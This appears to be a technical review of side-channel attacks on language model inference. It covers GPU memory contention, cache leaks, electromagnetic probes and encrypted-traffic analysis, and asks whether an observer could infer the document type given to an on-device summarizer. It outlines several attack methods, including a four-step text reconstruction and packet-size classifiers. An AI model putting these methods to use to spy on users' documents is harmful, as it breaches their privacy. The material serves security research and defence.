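The same measurement can show whether a model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. The results varied greatly by model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 95.5% over 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% and 82% in two runs, third run failed |
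| Llama 3.1 8B | No better than guessing in one run, two runs failed |
| Mistral 7B | No signal, because it refused only 2 of 22 prompts |

Llama took 90 to 120 seconds longer to answer than to refuse, so the failure there came from the measurement rather than the model's behaviour. Mistral usually answered the prompts at full length, so there was no difference to measure.

An observer could easily confuse a summarizer's refusal with the summary of a short email, because both keep the model busy for only a few seconds. The experiment avoided this problem by comparing refusals with much longer answers.

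### When the server attack fails

Several conditions stopped the attack or weakened it:

- On an otherwise idle machine, the attacker detected nothing without first creating extra memory traffic.
- Requests one second apart or less merged into a single long one. A web page that summarizes a contract in chunks would probably have this effect, so the attacker would see one long job instead of 20 calls. The job would still take longer for a longer document.
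- A widely used combination of server programs, vLLM and LMCache, wrote to main memory in short bursts. The attacker could not tell whether it was active, scoring 0.495 to 0.497 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- A 7-billion-parameter model that took about 1.3 seconds per token also gave almost no signal, with a score of 0.53.
- When artificial traffic used the attacker's own memory controller, the attacker's reads slowed by 336 nanoseconds. When it used a different controller, they slowed by only 0.3 nanoseconds.

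It is unclear whether the channel exists on phones and laptops. The channel seems to depend on how a computer translates the memory addresses a GPU uses. On the workstation, the signal disappeared when the experimenters turned this translation off and returned when they turned it back on. They expect a similar effect on any machine that keeps the translation tables in main memory, but they tested only a workstation and two servers. On a device with one shared pool of memory, the model need not overflow from a GPU's own memory into main memory, so the steady writing that produced the signal may be absent.

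A laptop with a separate graphics card is a closer match, at least when the model is too large for the card. On such a laptop, the attacker might not need a second GPU, because an ordinary program on the server's CPU detected artificial GPU traffic with a score of 0.93. The experimenters did not repeat that test with a language model.

### PAGE404 and the total token count

*PAGE404*, from October 2026, uses a different delay. Nvidia's GH200 combines a processor and a GPU in one module and moves frequently used data from the processor's memory to the GPU's. The GPU's driver software moves this data for all users, so when one user's program keeps the driver busy, another user's data takes longer to move. The attacker needs an ordinary account and a partition of the same GPU. Nvidia designed these partitions to be isolated from each other.

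Recordings made while Gemma 3 1B answered a prompt showed the program starting, a prefill period, and a distinctive pattern when the program shut down after decoding. The attacker used the position of the shutdown pattern to estimate how many tokens the model had processed. The estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average and accounted for 92% of the variation in token counts.

This error would probably be larger for a summarizer. The test used only 20 prompts, and the data split suggests that recordings of the same prompts appeared in both training and testing. The attacker also estimated only the total of the input and output lengths, not each one separately, even though the end of prefill was visible in the recordings.

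A single token total is poorly suited to summarization because output tokens take much longer than input tokens. At Pixel 9 Pro speeds, 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens would take about 11 seconds, while 1,050 input tokens and 50 output tokens would take about 6.6 seconds. Both add up to 1,100 tokens, but an estimator that converts time directly into total tokens would produce different totals for them.

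A summarizer in Chrome would also not show the shutdown pattern after each document, because Chrome keeps an idle model in memory for several minutes. Phones and ordinary laptops lack the GH200's system for moving data, so the attack does not carry over directly to them.

The same channel can also identify the model, which an observer needs to know for calibration. The attacker was about 94% accurate at recognizing which of 20 language models was running. Accuracy fell to 72% when the experimenters trained the classifier at one cloud provider and tested it at another.

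Nvidia told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and customers who do not trust each other do not share its NVLink connection. The researchers reply that the attack does not require those customers to share it.

### When equal-length inputs take different times

Contention can sometimes reveal more than length. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a server model with a hidden instruction either to ask for approval before taking an important action or to act first. The two instructions had the same number of tokens, and the model had processed its instruction before the attacker began timing. The attacker still identified the instruction with 94.17% balanced accuracy.

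The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some parts of the network for each token. The hidden instruction affected which parts the model used for the same task, and the software ran each part separately, so the total time changed. Accuracy was 88.82% even on tasks where the model made the same decision under both instructions.

The measurement slowed the model considerably. The table shows the results of a separate comparison of how often the attacker took a measurement.

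| Pause between measurements | Accuracy | Median time for the model's task |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements | – | 2.5 s |
| 5 milliseconds | 62.5% | 3.8 s |
| 1 millisecond | 93.8% | 7.5 s |
| None | 95.8% | 11.8 s |

A user might well notice that a summary was taking three times as long as usual. A less intrusive measurement was only a little better than guessing.

The attacker also had to share the same GPU, know the exact task and both possible instructions, and time each combination in advance. Someone trying to classify an unfamiliar document would have no such timings to compare against. The effect also depends on the model choosing between experts, which a model that uses all its weights for every token does not do. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, with its prompt-dependent loading, might have a similar leak, but the server result does not show that it does.

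### Recovering the text itself

Some observers can recover much of the text without estimating timing. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) did this with local models on Intel computers, and *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) did it on an Apple M1 computer. All three inferred tokens from changes in a cache, which are much more detailed than the total number of cache misses recorded in the image experiment. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026) instead used the electromagnetic signals that a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, gives off while running a model.

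| Study | What the observer needs | What the observer recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | An ordinary program that shares memory with the model file, and a model that looks up tokens on the main processor | Output with an average character error of 5.2%, and short inputs with 17.3% |
| Weiss and colleagues | An ordinary program on the same physical processor core, shared tokenizer software, and a chance to query the model beforehand | The meaning of 57% to 93% of full text replies, depending on the setup |
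| Xu and colleagues | An ordinary program on the main processor | At best, 94.8% accuracy for input keywords and 88.9% for output tokens, on two small models |
| *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* | A probe against the circuit board, and training data from a similar device | Individual words from a known list of 50, with 97.2% accuracy |

Gao and colleagues' attack relies on the table in which a model looks up each token before processing it. The model handles input tokens in parallel, so the observer learns which tokens occurred but not their order. A second language model then tries to put them in order. For inputs of about 200 tokens, the reconstructed wording was about one-third similar to the original, but its meaning remained close to the original's.

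A summarizer's input is usually much longer, so its exact wording would probably be even harder to recover. But an observer who wants only the document type hardly needs the word order. A jumble of words that includes "tenant", "landlord" and "deposit" almost certainly comes from a lease. The summary is easier to recover because the model writes it one token at a time, and the summary alone would normally reveal the type.

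The attack worked with all ten software frameworks that Gao and colleagues tested on the main processor, and with nine of them when a GPU did most of the computation. The tenth framework performed the token lookup on the GPU, where the observer could not see it.

Weiss and colleagues use a later step, in which the software converts each output token into text. The observer must first learn what the tokens look like in the cache. Learning this from 250 specially chosen queries took about six minutes and gave a success rate above 55% on the first part of a reply. Learning it from ordinary questions worked about as well but took roughly three hours.

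Success was lower in more realistic conditions. The observer recovered the meaning of the first part of a reply 30% of the time on a live assistant called OpenClaw, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test. A newer Intel processor reduced the rate to between 32% and 38%.

A language model graded whether each reconstruction had the right meaning, and some of its grades were lenient. One reconstruction graded as a success turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. That would be a serious error for someone who wanted the diagnosis, but the reconstruction still mentioned fatigue and sleep problems, which might be enough to suggest a medical document.

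Xu and colleagues' result is especially relevant to laptops because Apple's chips let the main processor and GPU share a cache. A program on the main processor could detect which parts of that cache the GPU had used. The quoted accuracies are for TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium and may not apply to the best current laptop models, which are much larger and newer.

The electromagnetic recordings also reveal timing. One recording shows a long prefill period followed by a separate block for each decode step, so an observer could count the output tokens. To recover the words, the experimenters collected 2,415 recordings for each of 50 words related to health or privacy. They fixed the processor's speed and made the model reply with a set opening word followed by the target word, whereas an ordinary summary would be less predictable.

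For words outside the training list, an improved version of the attack placed the correct token, from a vocabulary of 128,256, among its top 100 guesses 67% of the time. A simpler classifier could choose only from the 50 known words, but its confidence remained unusually high for unfamiliar medical words. The experimenters argue that this confidence alone could reveal a medical topic. Identifying a topic is close to inferring a document type, but they did not measure how accurately the confidence would identify medical documents.

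Because stronger observers can recover so much of the text, timing matters mainly to weaker ones, such as an app that cannot share the model's memory or a program whose measurements are too coarse to distinguish individual tokens.

### What a phone lets one app learn

Many phone apps are in this weaker position. Phone operating systems generally prevent an app from opening another app's files or reading its processor use, which would obstruct an attack that needs the model file. Android also restricts access to the hardware performance counters that the image experiment used.

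Operating systems can close other sources of information. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from computers and servers. Linux restricted access to processor power readings after the PLATYPUS attack used them to recover encryption keys. Nvidia recommended disabling GPU telemetry on partitioned and confidential systems after another attack used power and temperature readings to identify a model's family.

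Phone restrictions are incomplete, since Ehsani and colleagues' Android app could still log battery readings. But those readings cover the whole phone, so they would not show which app caused a change.

An operating system also cannot easily stop an app from timing its own work. It can limit how much the app does in the background, where a spying app would normally be while the user summarizes a document in another app. This limit may not help with a system feature such as Pixel's notification summaries, because the model can run while the user is playing a game, and the game could keep timing its own work in the foreground. But notifications are usually short messages, so their summaries would offer little chance to distinguish a contract from a medical report.

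## Topic inference from encrypted streaming traffic

A network observer, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, cannot observe a summary that a phone generates itself. But some summarizers send work to a server, which may stream the summary back a few tokens at a time. Studies of such streams are the largest tests so far of how much the timing of generated text reveals about its subject.

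### Which summarizers use a server

Several current products summarize some texts on the device and others on a server:

- **Apps built on Apple's models.** In a developer video, Apple (2026) demonstrates an app that summarizes an article on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. The developer chooses between this and the on-device model by changing one line of code.
- **Firefox for iOS.** According to Mozilla's *Use Firefox to summarize webpages*, an iPhone 15 Pro or later running iOS 26 summarizes pages of up to 3,000 words itself. Other iPhones send pages of up to 5,000 words to Mozilla's servers.
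- **Pixel Recorder.** Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a server system that lets the app summarize transcripts in more languages. Android Authority lists Mandarin, Hindi and French among them.
- **Samsung's Call Summary.** On the Galaxy S25, this feature uses both local and cloud processing, and Android Authority notes that users can switch the cloud part off.

A developer can make length the trigger, although it is not the documented trigger in any of these cases. According to a post in the Apple forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, the system does not handle overlong texts automatically, so each app has to split them or send them elsewhere. Apple's on-device model can handle up to 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 on newer devices with the 2026 software, and the server model can handle up to 32,768.

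Suppose an app uses the server only when a document is too long for the device. A newer iPhone would process a 5,000-word lease (about 6,700 tokens) itself, but an older one would send it to the server. Both would send the 9,000-word contract from the earlier examples. An observer who recognized the app's traffic could therefore tell, before the model had written anything, that the document was long.

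The size of the upload would reveal much more. Encryption hides the text but not normally its length, and the contract has about 48,000 characters while a 150-word email has about 800. Unless the app or service pads its uploads, an observer could estimate the document's length directly instead of inferring it from prefill time.

The server's operator may also keep a record of requests. Apple's privacy notice says the company may collect the approximate size of a request and its response, the feature used and the time taken. Apple does not link this data to the user's account. Users can export a report that shows which of their requests went to Private Cloud Compute.

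### Packet sizes and intervals

An encrypted packet is about as long as the text inside it plus a fixed overhead. If a service sends each token in its own packet, an observer can subtract the overhead and work out how many characters each token has. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky introduced this token-length attack in 2024.

The observer also sees when each packet arrives, so the stream provides both packet sizes and the intervals between packets. A local summarizer reveals at most something like the intervals, so the most useful experiments here are those that test sizes and intervals separately.

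### Picking out one topic

Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft made this comparison in *Whisper Leak*, which covers 28 models from commercial providers. Their attacker wants to identify chatbot users who ask about a particular sensitive subject. Their test case was the legality of money laundering.

They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question on this subject, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version to each chatbot 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so the providers could not answer from a stored copy, and recorded the size and arrival time of every encrypted record in the replies.

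For each model, they then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of training, so the test measured whether a classifier could recognize new wordings of the question.

The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the attacker loosens the threshold to catch more of the target conversations. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score slightly under 50%, which is the share of test conversations on the target topic. With the best classifier and data for each model, 13 of the 28 models scored 98% or more and another four scored above 97%. Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest score, 71.2%.

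### One conversation in 10,000

Very few conversations in real traffic would be about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target one. For 17 models, an attacker who set a strict enough threshold could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations without flagging any unrelated ones. For eight of these models, the attacker could catch half of the target conversations, still with no false positives.

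The 100% precision in this projection means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, which was much smaller than the simulated traffic. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among 2,340 would become about 4.3 among 10,000, which would reduce precision to 10.5% for an attacker who caught half the targets. That is the figure reported for four of the models. The test was therefore too small to show that a classifier with no false alarms would still have none after 10,000 conversations. Microsoft also cautions that these figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

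The results also describe the services as they were before OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI changed their streams in response to the research.

### Timing without packet sizes

McDonald and Bar Or trained each classifier on intervals alone, sizes alone, and both together. The table shows the best score among the three classifiers for some of the models. It also shows the median of these best scores over all 28 models.

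| Model and provider | Timing only | Size only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek | 65.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 76.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, Microsoft | 85.4% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 83.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 57.6% | 74.9% | 77.5% |
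| Median of all 28 | 72% | 98% | 98% |

For a typical model, packet sizes accounted for nearly all of the attack's success, and adding the intervals between packets did not improve it. Timing alone was better than guessing for every model, but its best scores ranged only from 57.6% to 85.4%. The strongest attack used packet sizes for 27 of the 28 models, so the 10,000-to-1 projections are a poor guide to what can be inferred from a local summarizer's token timing.

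Timing did about as well as size, or slightly better, on Claude 3 Haiku and the three Gemini models. These services put several tokens in each packet (an estimated 6 for Haiku and 18 to 56 for Gemini), which hides the length of individual tokens. Timing seems to matter more when sizes are less informative. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 nano had the highest timing score of all even though Microsoft sent its tokens one at a time.

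Some of the timing score may come from the length of the reply rather than the pattern of intervals between packets. The experimenters padded shorter sequences with zeros to equal length, so a classifier given only the intervals could still detect how many packets had arrived. If answers about money laundering tended to have a characteristic length, the classifier could have used it to identify them.

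It is unclear whether timing inference would work better or worse on a phone than on network traffic. The intervals between locally generated tokens contain no network delay, which would help the observer. But in plain decoding they are also nearly constant, so there would be little variation to learn from.

### Why a document type is a harder target

Questions about the legality of money laundering are much more alike than documents of the same type. Many of the 100 versions of the question ask for the same fact, so the replies were probably similar too. Contracts include leases, employment agreements and software licences, whose summaries have less in common. An attacker who wanted a classifier for contracts would have to train it on many kinds of contract.

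The unrelated questions were also easy to tell apart from the target. They included questions about rainbows, coding courses and plant cells, so the experiment does not show how well the attack would separate money laundering from a closer topic such as tax evasion.

McDonald and Bar Or also trained a separate classifier for each service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unauthorized AI agents on their computers, lists this requirement among the drawbacks of traffic analysis. The observer must have access to the network path as well, and gets only a probable answer that does not identify the program or the user.

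An observer can also identify the model from its traffic, at least from a short list. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) correctly identified the model behind a stream 95.7% of the time from a list of 10, and about 92% of the time from a list of 20. But most of this accuracy came from how the server grouped its packets, which has no equivalent in a local summary.

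### Ten diseases and ten kinds of clause

Zhang, Wu and colleagues studied medical and legal text in *NETECHO* (October 2025). They are a different team from Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, who studied output token counts. In the medical test, a chatbot received a patient's symptoms and had to choose the matching disease from a list. In the legal test, it received clauses from contracts. Each test had ten topics, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

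The attacker first looks for tokens that arrive in quick succession. DeepSeek's model can produce several tokens in one step, and its chatbot sends each token in a separate packet, so a burst of three packets followed by a pause means that one step produced three tokens. The attacker can group tokens this way from timing alone, then add each token's length using packet sizes.

| Chatbot | Medical, grouping only | Medical, with lengths | Legal, grouping only | Legal, with lengths |
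|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 73.3% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 92.9% |
| Custom chatbot using GPT-4o | 11.2% | 92.0% | 10.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3 32B with speculative decoding | 77.7% | 91.6% | 64.9% | 89.6% |

The GPT-4o chatbot had no useful pattern of bursts, and timing identified its topics no better than guessing. With the other two chatbots, which could generate several tokens per step, timing identified the right topic more than half the time. A Pixel that uses speculative decoding has similar bursts, while a device that uses plain decoding has none.

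However, the attacker found the grouping by counting the packets in each burst. Another app on the phone has no packets to count when it observes an on-device summarizer, so the chatbot results would apply better to an observer who could watch individual tokens appear.

The medical task was also easier than summarization in one respect. The model had to choose a disease, so its replies about patients with the same disease probably used similar words. Summaries of medical reports would vary more with the details of each case.

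*NETECHO* comes close to inferring document type in one experiment, which trains a single classifier on the medical and legal topics together. Combining the topics raised the error by only 0.5%, so the classifier rarely confused the two fields. But it probably used token lengths as well as grouping. The prompts in the two fields also had different formats, whereas a summarizer would use the same instruction for both kinds of document.

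In a larger test with 100 kinds of legal clause, the attack that used token lengths still identified the right kind 92% of the time on the GPT-4o chatbot. More classes were therefore not a serious obstacle when the data was detailed enough. Collecting the 80,000 examples for this test cost about $1,000.

### Reconstructing the conversation

The same team also tried to recover the text of the conversations, in four steps:

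1. Before the attack, the attacker sends thousands of prompts to the same chatbot and stores each conversation with its traffic.
2. The attacker records a victim's traffic and finds the stored conversations whose traffic is most similar.
3. A local language model writes a likely reply in the style of these examples, using only tokens that fit the recorded lengths. If the next two tokens have five and six characters, "Hello" and " world" would be allowed.
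4. A second model guesses the user's prompt. The attacker sends the guess to the chatbot, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process with the closest matches.

The team reports an average success rate of 95%, counting recovered text as a success if it is at least 50% similar to the original. This standard is lenient for the medical conversations, whose prompts followed a fixed template. The most similar stored prompts already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning before reconstruction began. The legal prompts are a better test, and reconstruction raised their score from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58.

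Without packet sizes, the third step loses its main constraint. An observer with only the timing of a local summary could still look for similar examples, but many different texts would fit it.

### Broad categories and unseen prompts

In a September 2026 benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues used broader categories than *Whisper Leak* and reached a different conclusion about timing. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models, 100 times per prompt. The prompts covered six categories: summarization, code generation, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests.

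Each model's classifier trained on 48 prompts and then categorized replies to the other 12. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Data from the reply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Timing only | 55.4% |
| Packet sizes only | 49.1% |
| All features | 67.4% |

The abstract gives a higher overall figure of 76.7%, but the detailed results support 67.4%.

Timing was a slightly better predictor than size here, though the gap is smaller than the variation between models. This is possibly because the models and the recording software ran on the same server, so the intervals contained very little network noise. In this respect, the experiment is closer to a local summarizer than *Whisper Leak* is. The timing data may also have reflected how the software split the text into packets, an effect the experiment could not fully separate from generation speed.

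Pouryousef and colleagues' classifiers recognized about 80% of the summarization replies, a higher share than for any other category. An observer might therefore be able to tell that a user is summarizing something. The benchmark treated all summaries as one category, so it did not test whether an observer could also tell a contract from a news article.

The test also used only ten prompts per category, so it covered little of the variety in ordinary use. Code and mathematics were confused most often, with about 15% of each mistaken for the other, because their replies had similar timing. Summaries of different document types would probably have even more in common, since they share a task and often a format.

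A classifier that saw only the uploaded requests was right 51.7% of the time, mainly because prompt length varied by category. The median encrypted request was 1,388 bytes for summarization and between 78 and 283 bytes for the other categories. These requests are all much smaller than a contract, so upload size should be a stronger clue when an app sends whole documents to a server.

### Tasks with many model calls

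In another part of the benchmark, groups of two to five AI agents worked together on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, running locally in Ollama. The experimenters recorded the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model.

The classifier identified the task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When the experimenters removed all size data, leaving only the timing, number and order of the exchanges, accuracy fell to between 54% and 59%, depending on how the agents communicated.

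However, the agents' tasks had different workflows. For instance, some required a database and others involved a debate. A summarizer that splits documents into chunks also makes many calls, but it follows the same procedure for every document.

An attack can also be much less accurate when its classifier was trained on different software from the target's. In the agent experiment, accuracy was 83% when the classifier was trained and tested on agents organized in the same way, but 52% when it was trained on one arrangement and tested on another.

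## How reliable the inference is across these cases

Success rates in these studies run from no better than guessing to nearly 100%, but much of that range comes from how the experimenters set up their tests. The table gives the main results. Where a study reports scores with and without packet sizes, the table uses the timing-only score, because a local summary has no packets.

| Study | What the observer measured | What the observer inferred | Classes (chance) | Result | Observer's access | Closed set? |
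|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Output tokens, input size | Label given to a text | 2 (50%) | 63–67% | Network | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Output tokens, input and output size | Language of a translation | 9 (11%) | 48% from one request | Network | Yes |
| Carlini and Nasr | Packet times | Medical or coding topic | 2 (50%) | 89.5–99.8% after ten messages | Network | Yes |
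| Wei and colleagues | Packet times | Which known question | 50 (2%) | 14.4% | Network | Yes |
| *Whisper Leak* | Packet times | One sensitive topic or not | 2 (just under 50%) | 57.6–85.4% AUPRC | Network | Partly |
| *NETECHO* | Packet bursts | Kind of contract clause | 10 (10%) | 10.5–64.9% | Network | Yes |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Packet times | Kind of task | 6 (16.7%) | 55.4% | Network | Yes |
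| *Shape and Substance* | Running time, cache misses | Kind of image | 4 (25%) | 84% | Program on the same computer | Yes |
| *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* | Delays in its own memory reads | Refusal or answer | 2 (50%) | Chance to 95.5%, excluding failed runs | Another GPU in the same server | Yes |
| *PolicySniff* | Delays in its own GPU work | Hidden instruction | 2 (50%) | 94.2% | The same GPU | Yes |

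In every row, the attacker had practised on the same kind of system and knew the possible answers in advance. The secret also affected how much work the model did or how steadily it worked. *Whisper Leak* comes closest to an open test, because its unrelated questions covered many subjects, but almost half of its test conversations were about the target topic.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

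Whether a score of 14.4% is better than one of 66.7% depends on how each is compared with guessing, and neither of the two measures used here suits every purpose. Wei and colleagues' attacker had 50 options, so 14.4% is about seven times the 2% expected from guessing, while 66.7% with two options is only 1.3 times the expected 50%. The 66.7% result is better when measured by how much of the distance from guessing to a perfect score it covers, which is a third, compared with 13% for the 14.4% result.

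The studies also use different scores. AUPRC is not a percentage of correct guesses, and it normally falls when the target becomes rarer, even with the same classifier. Some attackers had more data, such as the ten messages in Carlini and Nasr's test.

The choice of document types probably affects a study's score as much as anything else, and could make that score high or low.

### What one summary can show, and what ten can

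A hypothetical example shows how much a modest difference in summary length helps an observer tell document types apart. Suppose a summarizer writes an average of 90 tokens for news articles and 110 for contracts. Lengths for each type are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 tokens, and the two types are equally common. The observer knows all this and can count the tokens exactly.

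1. The best cutoff is halfway between the averages, at 100 tokens.
2. The cutoff is 10 tokens from each average, or 10 / 25 = 0.4 standard deviations.
3. In a bell curve, 65.5% of values fall on the correct side of such a cutoff, so the observer is right about 66% of the time.

No other rule based on length alone would do better. If the observer sees ten independent summaries and knows that all ten documents are of the same type, the average of the ten lengths has a standard deviation of 25 / √10 = 7.9 tokens. The cutoff is then 10 / 7.9 = 1.26 standard deviations from each type's average, and the observer is right about 90% of the time.

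Real summaries may not be independent. Ten leases from the same landlord probably resemble each other, so their summaries will tend to be similar in length. With a correlation of 0.3 between the summaries, ten of them would give about 74% accuracy, and even an unlimited number would give 77%.

The documents may also be a mixture. Five contracts and five news articles would average 100 tokens, exactly at the cutoff.

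### When the document type is rare

The example assumed that both types were equally common. A detector that catches 90% of medical reports and wrongly flags 5% of other documents would be right 92.5% of the time in a test with equal numbers of each. The table shows how its alarms over 10,000 documents change as medical reports become more or less common.

| Share of medical reports | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
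|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

If 1% of 10,000 documents are medical reports, the detector catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%.

Summary length alone would probably do far worse than this detector. In the earlier example, an observer who wanted to catch 90% of the contracts would have to lower the cutoff to 78 tokens, which would also flag about 68% of the news articles. If 1% of the documents were contracts, about 1.3% of the flagged documents would be contracts.

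### Document length is not document type

An observer can often estimate document length well if the software does not truncate the text. But length reveals the type only as far as the two are correlated for a particular user. In the log example, the reader knew the input length almost exactly, and a guess of "contract" would still have been wrong 70% of the time.

This makes it easy to design a misleading experiment. A classifier tested on short emails and long contracts could score close to 100% by measuring length alone, but it would fail on a long email thread and a two-page lease. *Shape and Substance* has a similar problem because it gave each kind of image a fixed shape.

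A fairer test would use contracts, medical reports and news articles of equal length. Carlini and Nasr took similar precautions with output length. In their test with two known prompts, they requested only 150 tokens each time. On the ChatGPT website, they used only the first 400 packets of each reply and discarded shorter replies. Their classifier still identified which of ten languages a story was in 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. It used packet sizes as well as times, so the result does not show how much timing contributed.

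For a local summarizer, matching both the input and output lengths should remove nearly all of the timing difference between document types, unless the device uses speculative decoding.

### Heat and power settings

So far the observer has known the exact number of tokens. An observer with only a timer must convert seconds into tokens, and the conversion changes as a device heats up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured this change by giving the same model the same 258-token prompt 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. The model's wording was not random, so each device generated essentially the same number of tokens every time.

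| Device | Fastest run, tokens per second | Later speed, tokens per second | Variation at later speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 1.2% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 4.2% |
| Laptop with Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 | 2.2% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H AI chip | 6.92 | 6.91 | 0.04% |

The iPhone took 20.2 seconds to generate 819 tokens in its fastest run and 35.1 seconds in its slowest. Most of the slowdown came within the first four runs. These results are for one unit of each device and one prompt, so other phones may behave differently.

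A slowdown like the iPhone's would throw off length estimates by more than the 20-token difference in the worked example. An observer who had calibrated on a cool phone would estimate a 90-token summary from a hot phone at 154 tokens. About 98% of contract summaries would still be estimated above the 100-token cutoff, but so would 90% of news summaries. Overall accuracy would drop from 66% to 54%.

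Small random variations are much less harmful. The 4.2% variation on the warm Galaxy would lower accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the summaries vary by much more. The observer's main problem is not knowing whether the phone is hot. A web page with access to the same model, for example, could time a known job on the device and correct for much of the slowdown.

Heat also slows prefill. The iPhone's prefill speed ranged from 506 to 1,028 tokens per second, so a document could appear about twice as long on a hot phone as on a cool one. That error could hide the difference in length between two news articles, but not between a short email and a long contract.

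A long document could also heat the phone by itself. If an app splits a contract into 20 chunks, the model runs 20 times in quick succession, much as it did in this experiment. The later chunks might then take longer, which would make the contract seem longer than it is.

Other measurements show both milder and more severe effects. *ThermE* (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model continuously on a small embedded computer. During the first 20 to 25 minutes, which included the first sustained drops in clock speed, the time to first token and the time per output token rose only 7% above their earlier averages.

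In *HybridInfer* (2026), the phone app crashed or the system stopped it after roughly 4 to 12 consecutive requests. Even when the app was relaunched for each request, 22 of 40 long prompts failed to finish within four minutes. Judging by the crash logs, the fault was probably in the model software and the graphics driver, so newer versions may fix the problem. On such a phone, an observer might be timing a failed request instead of a completed summary, although a failure would suggest a long document.

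Power settings can have a similar effect to heat. In *EnerInfer*, a model produced about 17 tokens per second at the default setting (690 in 40 seconds) and about 11 at an energy-saving one (1,784 in 165 seconds) before reaching the temperature limit. A laptop may also run more slowly on battery than on mains power. Tummalapalli and colleagues' laptop used only about 45% of its graphics card's power limit on battery, but they did not repeat the test with it plugged in.

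### Other activity on the device

Other apps can slow the model and interfere with the observer's measurements. The server study of shared memory found that two simultaneous generations were almost impossible to separate. Its detector found only two periods of activity across 60 requests.

The same study shows how slow changes in a system can inflate a test's score. The experimenters first set a detection threshold using the first ten requests and tested it on the last ten. It distinguished active periods from idle ones with a balanced accuracy of 88.5%. When they mixed early and late requests in both the training and test data, the score rose to 95.6%. A real attacker has to calibrate before the victim's request, so the lower figure is more relevant.

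### Profiles that stop working

An attacker who practises on another device may learn the wrong token counts even if both devices run the same model. When Tummalapalli and colleagues asked the model for a long essay on consciousness, it wrote 564 tokens on the Raspberry Pi, 646 on the Galaxy, 819 on the iPhone and 1,789 on the laptop. They attribute the differences to how each program splits text into tokens and formats the prompt. The devices also used different compressed versions of the model, which may have contributed.

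Software settings can matter even more for prefill. The same prompt took less than half a second on the iPhone and 91 seconds on the Galaxy. The Galaxy's software processed the prompt in small pieces, a setting the experimenters chose to limit overheating.

Updates can also make a profile obsolete, as Carlini and Nasr found with GPT-3.5. Their attacks on two Claude models stayed effective over the same month, while their attack on GPT-4 gradually became less accurate. An attacker may not know when a phone's model has changed.

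Changing the summary's format, for instance from a headline to seven bullet points, would make a profile obsolete too.

In the worked example, capping summaries at 100 tokens would not reduce the accuracy from one summary, because the observer only needs to know whether the summary reached the cutoff. A cap of 80 tokens would reduce accuracy from 66% to 61%, and a cap of 60 would reduce it to 55%. These figures assume that the software cuts off longer summaries. If the model instead adjusts its writing to fit the limit, the two types may become harder to distinguish.

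### Documents outside the known types

In ordinary use, many documents will fit none of the types that a closed-set classifier can assign. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on contracts and news articles, and a user summarizes ten of each along with 80 other documents, such as recipes, meeting notes and school letters. If the classifier labels half of those 80 as contracts, it will label 50 documents as contracts in total, including one news article. Only nine of the 50, or 18%, will be contracts.

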